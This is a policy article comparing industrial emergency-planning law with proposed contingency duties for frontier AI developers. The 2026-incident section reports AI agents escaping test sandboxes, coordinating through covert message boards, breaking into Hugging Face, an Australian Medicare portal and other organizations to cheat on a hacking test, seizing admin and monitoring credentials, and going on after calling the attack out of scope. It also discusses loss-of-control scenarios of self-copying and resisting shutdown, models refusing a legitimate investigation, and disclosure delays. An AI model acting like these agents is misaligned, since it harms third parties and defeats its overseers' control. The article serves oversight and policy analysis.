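# Emergency Contingency Planning Duties for Operators of Advanced and High-Risk AI Systems

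## What a contingency planning duty requires

A contingency planning duty is a legal obligation on an operator, the organization that runs a hazardous installation and can act on it, to prepare for the failure of its own safeguards. The operator must write down what it will do if a serious accident starts, keep the people and equipment to do it, rehearse with public authorities, and answer to a regulator for the result. Operators of nuclear power stations, chemical works, oil tankers and large banks all have some version of this duty. It is a much newer question whether companies that build and run advanced artificial intelligence should have it too.

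*Major accident hazards* (Institute for European Environmental Policy, 2022) separates the routine risks of a plant in normal operation from the exceptional risks of an activity that gets out of control, such as fires, explosions and massive emissions. The contingency planning duty covers only the exceptional risks. An operator must plan for its valves failing even if it has every reason to trust them.

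Under Article 12 of *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), the current EU law on chemical accidents, a contingency plan must aim to contain and control incidents, protect people and the environment from a major accident, inform the public and the emergency services, and provide for clean-up afterwards. The operator writes a plan for its own site and gives the authorities the information they need to write an off-site plan, which covers effects beyond the site.

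### The disasters behind the laws

Legislators and regulators wrote most of these rules in the years after a disaster. On 10 July 1976, an uncontrolled reaction at a chemical plant in Meda, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin that spread over neighbouring Seveso. The European Community responded in 1982 with the first "Seveso Directive", and the current version covers some 11,000 sites, as Magenta reports in *Seveso, 50 years on* (2026). The CORDIS notice *Control of major accident hazards involving dangerous substances* also lists accidents at Flixborough and Beek among the directive's causes.

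The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, adopted its emergency planning rule in response to the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident ended without a general evacuation, but it exposed the existing planning requirements as unsatisfactory, according to the NRC's *History of Emergency Preparedness*. The 1980 rule made a satisfactory emergency plan a condition of every new operating licence. The NRC explained that it preferred better planning both to doing nothing and to an immediate shutdown, which would have hurt the nation's energy supply. Regulators generally impose planning duties when they have decided to let a dangerous activity continue.

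In December 1984 methyl isocyanate escaped from the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA)* traces the 1986 US law to that release.

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. The federal government had kept an oil spill plan since 1968, when officials drew one up after watching Britain deal with the wreck of the Torrey Canyon. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* explains that the 1990 act also required tank vessels, offshore facilities and certain onshore facilities to submit response plans.

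Banks were the last to face a planning duty. When Lehman Brothers failed in the 2008 crisis, it had taken no specific steps to prepare for bankruptcy, because no rule required them and the firm saw no need. That left the government to choose between a disorderly failure and public support, according to the Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)*. In response, the Dodd-Frank Act requires large banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", for their own orderly failure.

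### Four things that are not contingency plans

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an installation is safe enough to run. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, list it among the tools from nuclear energy and other safety-critical industries that could be applied to AI. A contingency plan is for when that argument turns out to be wrong, or an unlikely accident happens anyway. European law has treated the two as separate requirements from the beginning. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (1982) required a manufacturer to prove that it had identified its hazards and adopted appropriate safety measures, and also to submit emergency plans. A strong safety case can still reduce the planning required. The current directive lets an authority dispense with the off-site plan if the operator's safety report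 justifies it and the authority gives reasons, but Article 12 contains no matching exemption for the operator's own plan.

A duty to report incidents is separate from a duty to plan for them, because a report follows the event. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *What is EPCRA?*, sections 301 to 303 of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 cover emergency planning, while section 304 requires a facility to report a release immediately and follow up in writing. The European Seveso Directive of 1982 required a manufacturer to tell the authorities after a major accident, among other things, which emergency measures it had taken. An operator with only a reporting duty could fully comply with that requirement by answering "none". The two duties partly overlap in the first alarm call, since a good plan settles in advance who makes it and to whom.

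Liability determines who pays for harm. Under the Oil Pollution Act, the party responsible for a spill owes the cost of restoring damaged natural resources, the value lost until they are restored, and the cost of assessing the damage. These payments compensate for the spill but do not stop the oil. Nuclear law shows this limit most clearly. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what US operators owe for an accident, and Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability does not change the risk of harm.

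Fear of liability can push an operator to prepare. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. One could infer that a court might also hold an AI company negligent for lacking an inexpensive way to respond to an emergency. But the ruling would come only after a loss, and other operators would have to guess what else they should have ready.

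A government's power to intervene is the last of the four. Before 1990, responsibility for American oil spills was unclear, and critics thought the law relied too heavily on the spiller to clean up. The Oil Pollution Act gave the President authority to clean up immediately with federal resources, or to monitor or direct the spiller's efforts. In practice, the Coast Guard or the EPA exercises this authority. The act also requires operators to have their own plans. An official who takes charge of an emergency still needs equipment, trained people and knowledge of the installation, and the operator has much of this. The same would presumably be true for an official who ordered an AI company to shut a system down.

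### The seven parts of the duty

A duty that only tells operators to have a plan achieves little. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, told applicants for reactor licences to outline their procedures for radiological emergencies. The NRC describes the plans of that period as "vague and sketchy". Staff proposed a list of what plans should contain in 1970, and more detailed guidance followed in 1977 and a study of which accidents to plan for in 1978. Licences did not depend on the resulting plans until after Three Mile Island. These additions, made over two decades, are most of what makes the duty effective. Across the industrial regimes, the duty has seven parts.

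1. Coverage: which operators must have a plan. Chemical law usually draws the line at a quantity of a listed substance. Bank law looks to the size and complexity of the firm.
2. The planning basis, meaning the set of accidents, with their size and speed, that the plan must be able to meet. The NRC's study of 1978 called for a "spectrum of accidents" in place of a single scenario, while the Oil Pollution Act asks for a response to a worst-case spill.
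3. Emergency levels and notification. Someone has to declare the emergency and raise the alarm, and the European Union's directive requires the plan to name the persons, or at least their positions, with authority to set it in motion.
4. Means of response. A tanker need not carry everything that a worst-case spill would demand, but its owner must be able to call on the people and equipment, typically under a contract signed beforehand.
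5. Joint planning with public authorities, who have powers that no company has. In the United States local committees write the chemical emergency plans, and facilities with enough of a listed substance must cooperate.
6. Exercises and revision. European operators and authorities must review and test their plans at least every three years and take account of new technical knowledge and of changes at the site.
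7. Enforcement, which may fall on the permission to operate. Without a plan, a vessel or facility under the Oil Pollution Act generally may not handle oil. A bank that fails to repair a deficient plan can face stricter capital rules or limits on its growth, and eventually an order to sell parts of its business.

The parts depend on one another. Even a well-rehearsed plan is of little use if it addresses the wrong accident or if nobody has authority to start it.

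### The AI terms

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called model weights, which a developer sets by training the model on large amounts of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A deployer puts a model to use, for instance in a bank's customer service or a hospital's records office, and a third company may own the computers on which it runs. The developer, the deployer or the owner of the computers might be the "operator", depending on the purpose, whereas a refinery's operator is usually clear.

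An agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. Given a goal, it can work through many steps with little supervision, such as writing and running programs, browsing the web or sending messages. Much of the concern about emergencies involves agents, because a system that can act on other people's computers can also do damage there.

In the EU's AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal class that depends mainly on what a system is for. Kierans and colleagues list biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement among the areas it covers, so software that ranks job applicants is included. The most capable general models fall into a separate class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. A modest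 program can therefore be "high-risk" while the far more powerful model it is built on is regulated under other rules.

The difference also affects when a plan must be ready. Kierans and colleagues argue that systemic risks can arise during training, before any customer uses the model. The EU's chemical directive requires a new establishment to have its plan ready before it starts operating. If their argument is right, a comparable rule for frontier models would have to count training and the developer's internal use as operation.

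### Four kinds of AI emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three scenarios for the US government. In the misuse scenario, users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons. The system may be running as usual, and the danger comes from what people do with its answers.

Another scenario is that a foreign actor steals the model's weights. The thief can then run the model on its own hardware, where the developer can't enforce its safeguards or shut the model down.

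The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operator's control and regaining control is costly or impossible. In the scenario, a company under competitive pressure hands much of its AI research to a new model, progress accelerates, and the resulting systems become able to copy themselves and resist shutdown. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to contact. The scenario was hypothetical in 2024, but by 2026 developers had real incidents of their own to handle. Wasil and colleagues present their scenarios as plausible, not as forecasts, and concede that the threats would be considerably less likely if all of their assumptions about AI progress proved false. A planning duty usually requires only that a threat be plausible, so a refinery has to plan for an explosion even if one is unlikely.

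A fourth kind of emergency, which their scenarios do not cover, is the sudden loss of an AI service on which others depend. If hospitals, banks or power companies have built their work around one model, losing it is an emergency whatever the cause. The operator may even cause the loss while responding to another emergency, since the obvious way to stop a misbehaving system is to switch it off. The nearest industrial precedent, though the comparison is an inference, is the bank resolution plan, which is meant to let a bank fail without bringing down its customers and counterparties.

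Wasil and colleagues make ten recommendations, all to government. They include emergency drills, hotlines with expert staff, resident auditors inside AI companies and agreed triggers for a response. In industrial terms, this is mostly off-site planning, and it presupposes that the operator has done the on-site planning.

### How an AI system differs from a chemical plant

Commentators disagree about how much of the industrial model applies to AI. Kierans and colleagues describe one camp that would transfer existing controls to frontier AI with minor adjustments, and another that finds the classic hazard-analysis tools useful only with continuous monitoring after release. They side with a third, which would match each instrument to a type of harm. Contingency plans for AI differ from industrial ones in three main ways.

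A chemical plant and its inventory stay in one place, so the European directive of 1982 could sensibly add up the stocks of one manufacturer's installations if they were less than 500 metres apart. Model weights are a file, so the same model can run in many data centres at once, including some that belong to other companies. Shutting it down then means finding and stopping every copy. That may be impossible after a theft or a public release, which is why Wasil and colleagues want security for the weights of sufficiently capable systems in place before anyone builds those systems.

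Harm from an AI system also has no fixed radius. American nuclear planning uses a 10-mile zone for the radioactive plume and a 50-mile zone for contaminated food and water, so a map shows which counties must take part. An AI agent that breaks into computers, or a user who follows a model's instructions, may do harm on another continent. An AI operator therefore cannot use a map to identify the authorities it should plan with, and the local fire brigade is a poor model for them. Banks have a similar problem, since a failing bank does its damage through contracts and markets.

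The hardest difference is that the operator may not know an accident has begun. The 1982 directive defined a major accident by examples people tend to notice, such as a major emission, fire or explosion. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the model can recognise when its developers are testing it, and the evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were lying. Kierans and colleagues add that systems a company uses only internally might establish themselves beyond its own computers while remaining invisible to regulators. A plan that waits for a confirmed accident would start too late in such cases, or never. European Union chemical law partly addresses this problem by also requiring operators to act on an uncontrolled event that "could reasonably be expected to lead to a major accident". For AI, someone would have to decide in advance which signs are suspicious enough to trigger the plan.

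## How AI developers handled the emergencies of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced that decision several times. Its staff saw signs of trouble in May, June and early July, but work continued. Then its AI agents broke into another company's systems. Over the following weeks, more incidents came to light at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. These incidents are early evidence of how developers behave when their safeguards fail, though much of that evidence comes from the developers themselves.

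### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a prototype kept for internal research. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. Agents running on these models got out of a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, without being told to, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for a way to cheat on the test.

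Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but had found a shared place to leave messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

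OpenAI had at least three chances to catch the problem earlier, according to its technical report of 26 August. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitor flagged odd network activity. Responders traced it to the hacking test and also found a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after agents overloaded and knocked out an internal software service, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the security holes they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

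The leaders handling the July incident did not know that agents were writing to each other, although colleagues had seen it in May and again in June. The information apparently never reached anyone who both understood it and could act on it.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate real alarms from noise, and the pattern of alarms revealed the intrusion. Staff fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but did not yet know whose model it was.

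To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff wanted an AI model to read more than 17,000 logged events, many of them containing real attack commands. The commercial models they tried first unexpectedly refused, because the providers' safety filters cannot distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model vetted and ready beforehand. Tanker owners similarly arrange clean-up contracts in advance.

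On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitors detected unusual account activity in its own research systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files agents had collected, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them. This reply led OpenAI to realise that both companies were investigating the same incident, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

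Nine days had passed since the first break-in. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to the August technical report, the 19 July alarm came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, an attack that the company describes as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have learned of its role much later, or only from the victim. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew of it.

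### Ten days to contain a model

The alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, a group of linked computers. They also got hold of credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.

On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test from running, cut outgoing network access for this class of research and disabled the message boards. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July teams had reported that all work with the prototype's model family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights away. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. On 29 July staff shut down another saved version from the same family, which they had found only after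 the main shutdown.

This was close to the easiest possible case of containment. The weights had not leaked, the model had no customers, and the company trying to stop it controlled the systems it ran on. The company still took ten days after the alarm to find the last version. An operator whose model runs in other companies' data centres or inside a hospital's software would presumably need longer.

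The reliability of this account depends partly on the investigators' access and independence. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and received more than a thousand transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators stated that no redaction affected their conclusions except where noted. They also admitted that wanting developers to remain willing to invite investigators had influenced some of their drafting.

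Their findings about the agents seem solid, but their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and they did not check the claims in the company's report. CrowdStrike, a security firm retained as an expert to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers, helped validate key findings. The public still relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of its response to the Hugging Face attack. European chemical law, by contrast, has required operators to report their emergency measures to the authorities.

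### What the companies found when they looked back

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing its models' earlier activity. In mid-August it found that one of them had got into several Australian government systems in June, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent had been researching public medical spending and found a way around the portal's access restrictions. The Australian government had not noticed either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

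OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency concerned. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian. Services Australia informed the national cyber security centre on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Albanese's office heard only on the weekend before he made the breach public, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

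OpenAI did not know what had happened for about the first two months of the 84 days. It then waited almost four weeks to tell the victim, because it wanted to finish its investigation and give a complete account. The company has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay. The second was a matter of policy, and a rule written beforehand, with a named contact on each side, would have removed most of it with very little effort. The email's slow passage through Canberra suggests that the government needed such a rule too.

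OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to check whether its own models had ever escaped a test unnoticed. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations from supposedly sealed environments, as early as April. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, one of the models placed malicious code in a software repository and tried to access money without authorization. Anthropic deserves some credit for checking and for publishing within days of OpenAI's announcement. But it checked because of a competitor's incident, and by then it had missed the earliest breach for about three months.

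In a fourth incident, earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Fortune (2026) writes that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks but that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. If the employees' account is right, slow detection did not cause the delay in OpenAI's confirmation.

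| Incident | Who noticed | Time until the operator knew | Who could stop the system | Whom the operator told, and when | Known use of a prepared plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Hugging Face first; OpenAI after agents attacked its own systems | 9 days from the first break-in | OpenAI; the victim could only expel the agents from its servers | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | OpenAI had a plan but does not mention it in its account of the initial response |
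| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | OpenAI, in a later review | About two months | OpenAI; the agency could have blocked access, had it noticed | Services Australia on 10 September | None known |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | Anthropic, in a later review | About three months for the earliest breach | Anthropic | The public on 30 July | None known |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | OpenAI staff, according to unnamed employees | Unknown; staff reportedly knew for weeks before the news broke | OpenAI | The public, after Reuters had reported it | None known |

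In at least one case, a developer saw trouble while a model was in use and stepped in. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not shown, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and extra monitoring, and then let a limited group use the model again. The post appeared on 20 July, the same day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The company could evidently stop a model when it was watching the model's work and understood what it saw.

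### The plan OpenAI already had

OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before the summer. It described the first response in July as a "whole-of-company" effort reporting to executives and did not say that anyone invoked the plan, though the plan might have played a part. OpenAI's announcements since August give some idea of what the plan lacked.

OpenAI is adding a protocol for misalignment, meaning cases where a model pursues something its developer did not intend. The protocol will list the behaviours that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a security boundary or unauthorized coordination between agents, and set a response for each level of severity. It will also specify more closely which teams take part and establish who may pause an activity, isolate a system, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. A European chemical plant must settle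 such authority before it opens. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had no clear rule for this kind of behaviour when they had to judge whether to stop a run.

Some changes were already in force by late August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It had such monitors before the attack, but they did not cover the tests in question. The most severe alerts page a responder at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. It is also building tools to halt a whole class of tests at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

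Half an hour is a sensible order of magnitude. In Willison's timeline, the agents went from a first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator control of several clusters in under 13 hours, so a rule measured in days would be useless. It is less clear whether the new rule would have stopped the run on 27 June. The responders to that alarm correctly found that agents were behaving strangely, but decided that it did not matter much. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause only if the system had classed the alert as severe, so much depends on how OpenAI defines its severity levels.

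OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had already tuned its review tools to this kind of behaviour when it reviewed the incident.

In the most expensive measure, OpenAI temporarily stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models meant for release. It used the time to strengthen the security of its research systems, and moved staff to safety work. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. The company accepted significant delay and did more than a minimal reading of any incident plan would require. But it decided for itself when to stop, what to stop and what evidence would justify restarting. A board-level committee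 and the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviewed the measures. In its published accounts, no outside authority had to approve the restart.

Under the announced protocol, OpenAI promises to coordinate notices to affected parties "where appropriate" but sets no deadline. The protocol's four elements also do not include a rehearsal. The Medicare case shows why a deadline matters. OpenAI had already found the Australian breach when it published its lessons on 26 August, but Services Australia did not receive the email until 15 days later.

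### Were these ordinary security failures?

Many security specialists would find much of this story familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons are old ones: isolating whatever executes code, limiting what each credential can do, and not assuming that investigation tools will work on real attack material. On this view, only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new. OpenAI's own report offers considerable support for this view. It describes credentials shared across many separate tests and concludes that basic security measures remain as vital as ever. If this view explains everything that happened, AI developers need competent security departments, and a special planning duty for AI adds little.

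OpenAI acknowledges the security failures but says misaligned behaviour also contributed. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. During the attack, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their assignment but carried on, while others refused to take part. Better isolation would have contained all the agents, but the lack of it does not explain why so many tried to escape. The Center for AI Safety expects more escapes because it thinks AI capabilities are advancing much faster than computer security. Members of Congress have introduced bills on shutting down AI systems.

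For emergency planning, the events of 5 to 8 July are the strongest evidence against the ordinary-security view. Responders found a compromised service, closed the known holes, told the software's maker and restarted the tests two days later. That is roughly how one treats a software fault, but the agents looked for another way in and found one within a day. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it may take people from several specialist teams.

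A security specialist could fairly reply that good responders who find an unknown administrator account look for the intruder before they resume operations. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes a similar view and points to gaps in monitoring and governance. But in this case the intruder was the company's own product, doing a task the company had set, which made the activity easy to explain away. A responder trained only on outside attackers could understandably relax on learning that the suspicious traffic comes from an authorized test. A contingency plan for AI would have to treat that discovery as a reason to stop the test.

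## Which operators must have a plan

An operator must have an emergency plan if it exceeds a measurable threshold. An operator just below the threshold need not have one, however carelessly it runs its installation. Chemical law sets the threshold in tonnes, while AI legislators have mostly based it on the computing power used to train a model, together with the revenue of the company that trained it.

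### Tonnes, gallons and assets

The European Union's current Seveso directive, Seveso III, sets two thresholds for most of the substances it names. For chlorine they are 10 and 25 tonnes, and for anhydrous ammonia 50 and 200. Once a site reaches the lower figure, its operator must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. The operator must write an internal emergency plan only once the site reaches the higher figure and becomes an "upper-tier" establishment.

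The figures are lower for more dangerous substances. An operator needs an emergency plan for 5,000 tonnes of methanol or just 150 kilograms of methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal.

An operator might stay under every line by keeping moderate amounts of several substances. The directive closes this gap with an addition rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance (q) by its upper-tier threshold (Q) and adds up the results:

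q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

A site is upper-tier if the sum reaches 1. For example, a site might hold 12 tonnes of chlorine and 120 tonnes of ammonia. Either stock alone would put it in the lower tier, which requires no emergency plan. Together they give 12/25 + 120/200 = 0.48 + 0.60 = 1.08, so the operator must write one. Operators calculate separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards. Chlorine and ammonia both count towards the health sum because they are toxic to inhale.

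Operators must count the largest quantity likely to be on site at any one time, so reducing stock before an inspection doesn't lower the count. They must also count substances that a process could foreseeably generate if it went out of control, such as the dioxin at Seveso.

American chemical law has lower thresholds but applies them to each substance separately. The threshold under the Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program is 2,500 pounds of chlorine (about 1.1 tonnes) or 10,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia (about 4.5 tonnes) in a single process.

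For oil, the agency considers both storage volume and location. An onshore facility needs a response plan if it can store at least 42,000 gallons and transfers oil over water to or from vessels. Other facilities need one if they can store at least a million gallons and something makes a spill more likely or more harmful, such as poor secondary containment or a drinking-water intake that a spill could reach.

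Whether a bank must have a resolution plan depends mainly on its total assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion, but allowed the Federal Reserve to apply the duty to some banks above $100 billion.

### The tests for AI

The California law SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), set the pattern for US states. Like the Seveso directive, it has two tiers. A company that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations is a "frontier developer" and must report critical safety incidents. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they respond to such incidents.

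Illinois followed with an act that its governor signed on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York first defined a large developer as a company that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for its frontier models. The legislature replaced this definition with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

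The European test has a lower computing threshold and no revenue threshold, according to Kodama and Chen's guide for laboratory staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in Congress, measures both computing and revenue in dollars. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still in a House committee (*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

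| Law or bill | Computing used in training | Revenue | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million, company and affiliates | None on release or use |
| Illinois act | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million | Many duties start in 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million, company and affiliates | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at the state's accredited colleges exempt |
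| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 operations | None | Model deployed in the EU; the AI Office can grant a waiver |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Over $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million from the system itself | Operator offers the system to outside users; personal, academic and non-commercial uses exempt |

Unlike these tests, the Seveso III test for chemicals depends on how much of a substance is on the site. Training computation reflects how a developer made the model, and stays the same whether one copy is running or a million. The numbers in the table would be the same if seven agents had attacked Hugging Face instead of about 700. A threshold based on the computing power a company uses to run its models would be closer to measuring tonnes on site.

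The state laws also do not add up the computation used to train a developer's different models. A developer that trains five models with 9 × 10^25 operations each is covered by none of the three laws, even if the models work together. New York's original test added up a company's spending, but only across models that already counted as frontier models.

The revenue tests also have a timing problem, because the state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. A company whose sales rise sharply in February does not become a large frontier developer until the following January. A chemical operator, by contrast, has to count the substances that are likely to be present.

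### Four difficult cases

California's law can cover a model that no customer uses, such as OpenAI's prototype, because a developer's status depends on training a model, not releasing it, and the framework must address risks from internal use. But under the revenue test, a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would not need a framework, even if it trained an extremely capable model and used it only for its own research. It would still have to report critical safety incidents.

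The European and federal tests cover internal models less well than the state tests do. Kodama and Chen quote the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That exclusion would probably have covered OpenAI's prototype. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that an operator offers to others, although the Hugging Face attack helped prompt the bill.

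The second case is a cheaper model that can do everything an expensive one can. Its developer may have found a more efficient training method or used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. If training takes only 5 × 10^25 operations, the state laws do not apply. New York's original act covered part of this case. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it included distilled models with "similar or equivalent capabilities" if their computing cost more than $5 million. The definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) no longer includes them. This change aligned the law with California's and made compliance simpler for companies, but it removed the only provision in these state laws written for this case.

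The AI Act deals better with models trained with less compute, at least on paper. Its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations is only a presumption, so the European Commission can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

Open release is a harder case because it separates the company that trained a model from the people who run it. The original developer is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but it cannot recall or switch off copies that others have downloaded. A company that only downloads and runs the model is not treated as a developer under the law, because it has not trained anything.

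The law is less clear when that company trains the model further, which is known as fine-tuning. SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. Lawfare gives the example of the rental platform Airbnb, which uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, it might technically count as a frontier developer. If the law counted only the computation each company adds, however, firms could deploy near-frontier models with little oversight. Lawfare suggests counting the total computation but narrowing the definition of "frontier developer". That seems sensible, because a customer-service assistant needs some kind of emergency plan only if it can do serious harm, and the computation Alibaba used to train the original model is a poor guide to that.

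The Kill Switch Act would seem not to cover a developer that only published its model's weights, since the developer would not be operating the system for anyone. The Act might cover a company that hosted the model, if that company earned $500 million from that one model.

None of the American tests applies to a hospital or grid operator that depends on a model another company built. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the RAISE Act does not regulate deployers as a separate class, and a hospital that uses a model for its own patients is not offering it to outside users in the Kill Switch Act's sense. Chemical law takes nearly the opposite approach. Under the European Union's directive, the operator is whoever operates or controls the site, so a warehouse that stores another company's chlorine needs a plan on the same terms as the factory that made it. The manufacturer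 cannot plan for the warehouse because it doesn't know the building or the neighbours. Similarly, an AI developer does not know which hospital wards would be in trouble if its model stopped working.

Seveso III also requires authorities to identify groups of sites where one accident could set off or worsen another, and the operators of those sites must exchange information for their plans. A hundred hospitals that rely on the same model have a comparable problem, even if they are far apart. Revenue is only a rough measure of this dependence. A model might bring in $500 million from people writing emails, while one that earns far less schedules every ambulance in a region.

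### Should computing power decide?

Critics of computing thresholds usually object that they go out of date. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* broadly approves of SB 53 but warns that the law's fixed figure can stop matching the capability it was meant to capture. It says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a tenth of the computation after about four and a half years.

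Other companies start below the threshold and later cross it. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) expects advances in computing and continued investment to push more models over it. The law could then apply to a growing number of models that are no longer unusual for their time and, at the same time, miss some that are as capable as those it was written for.

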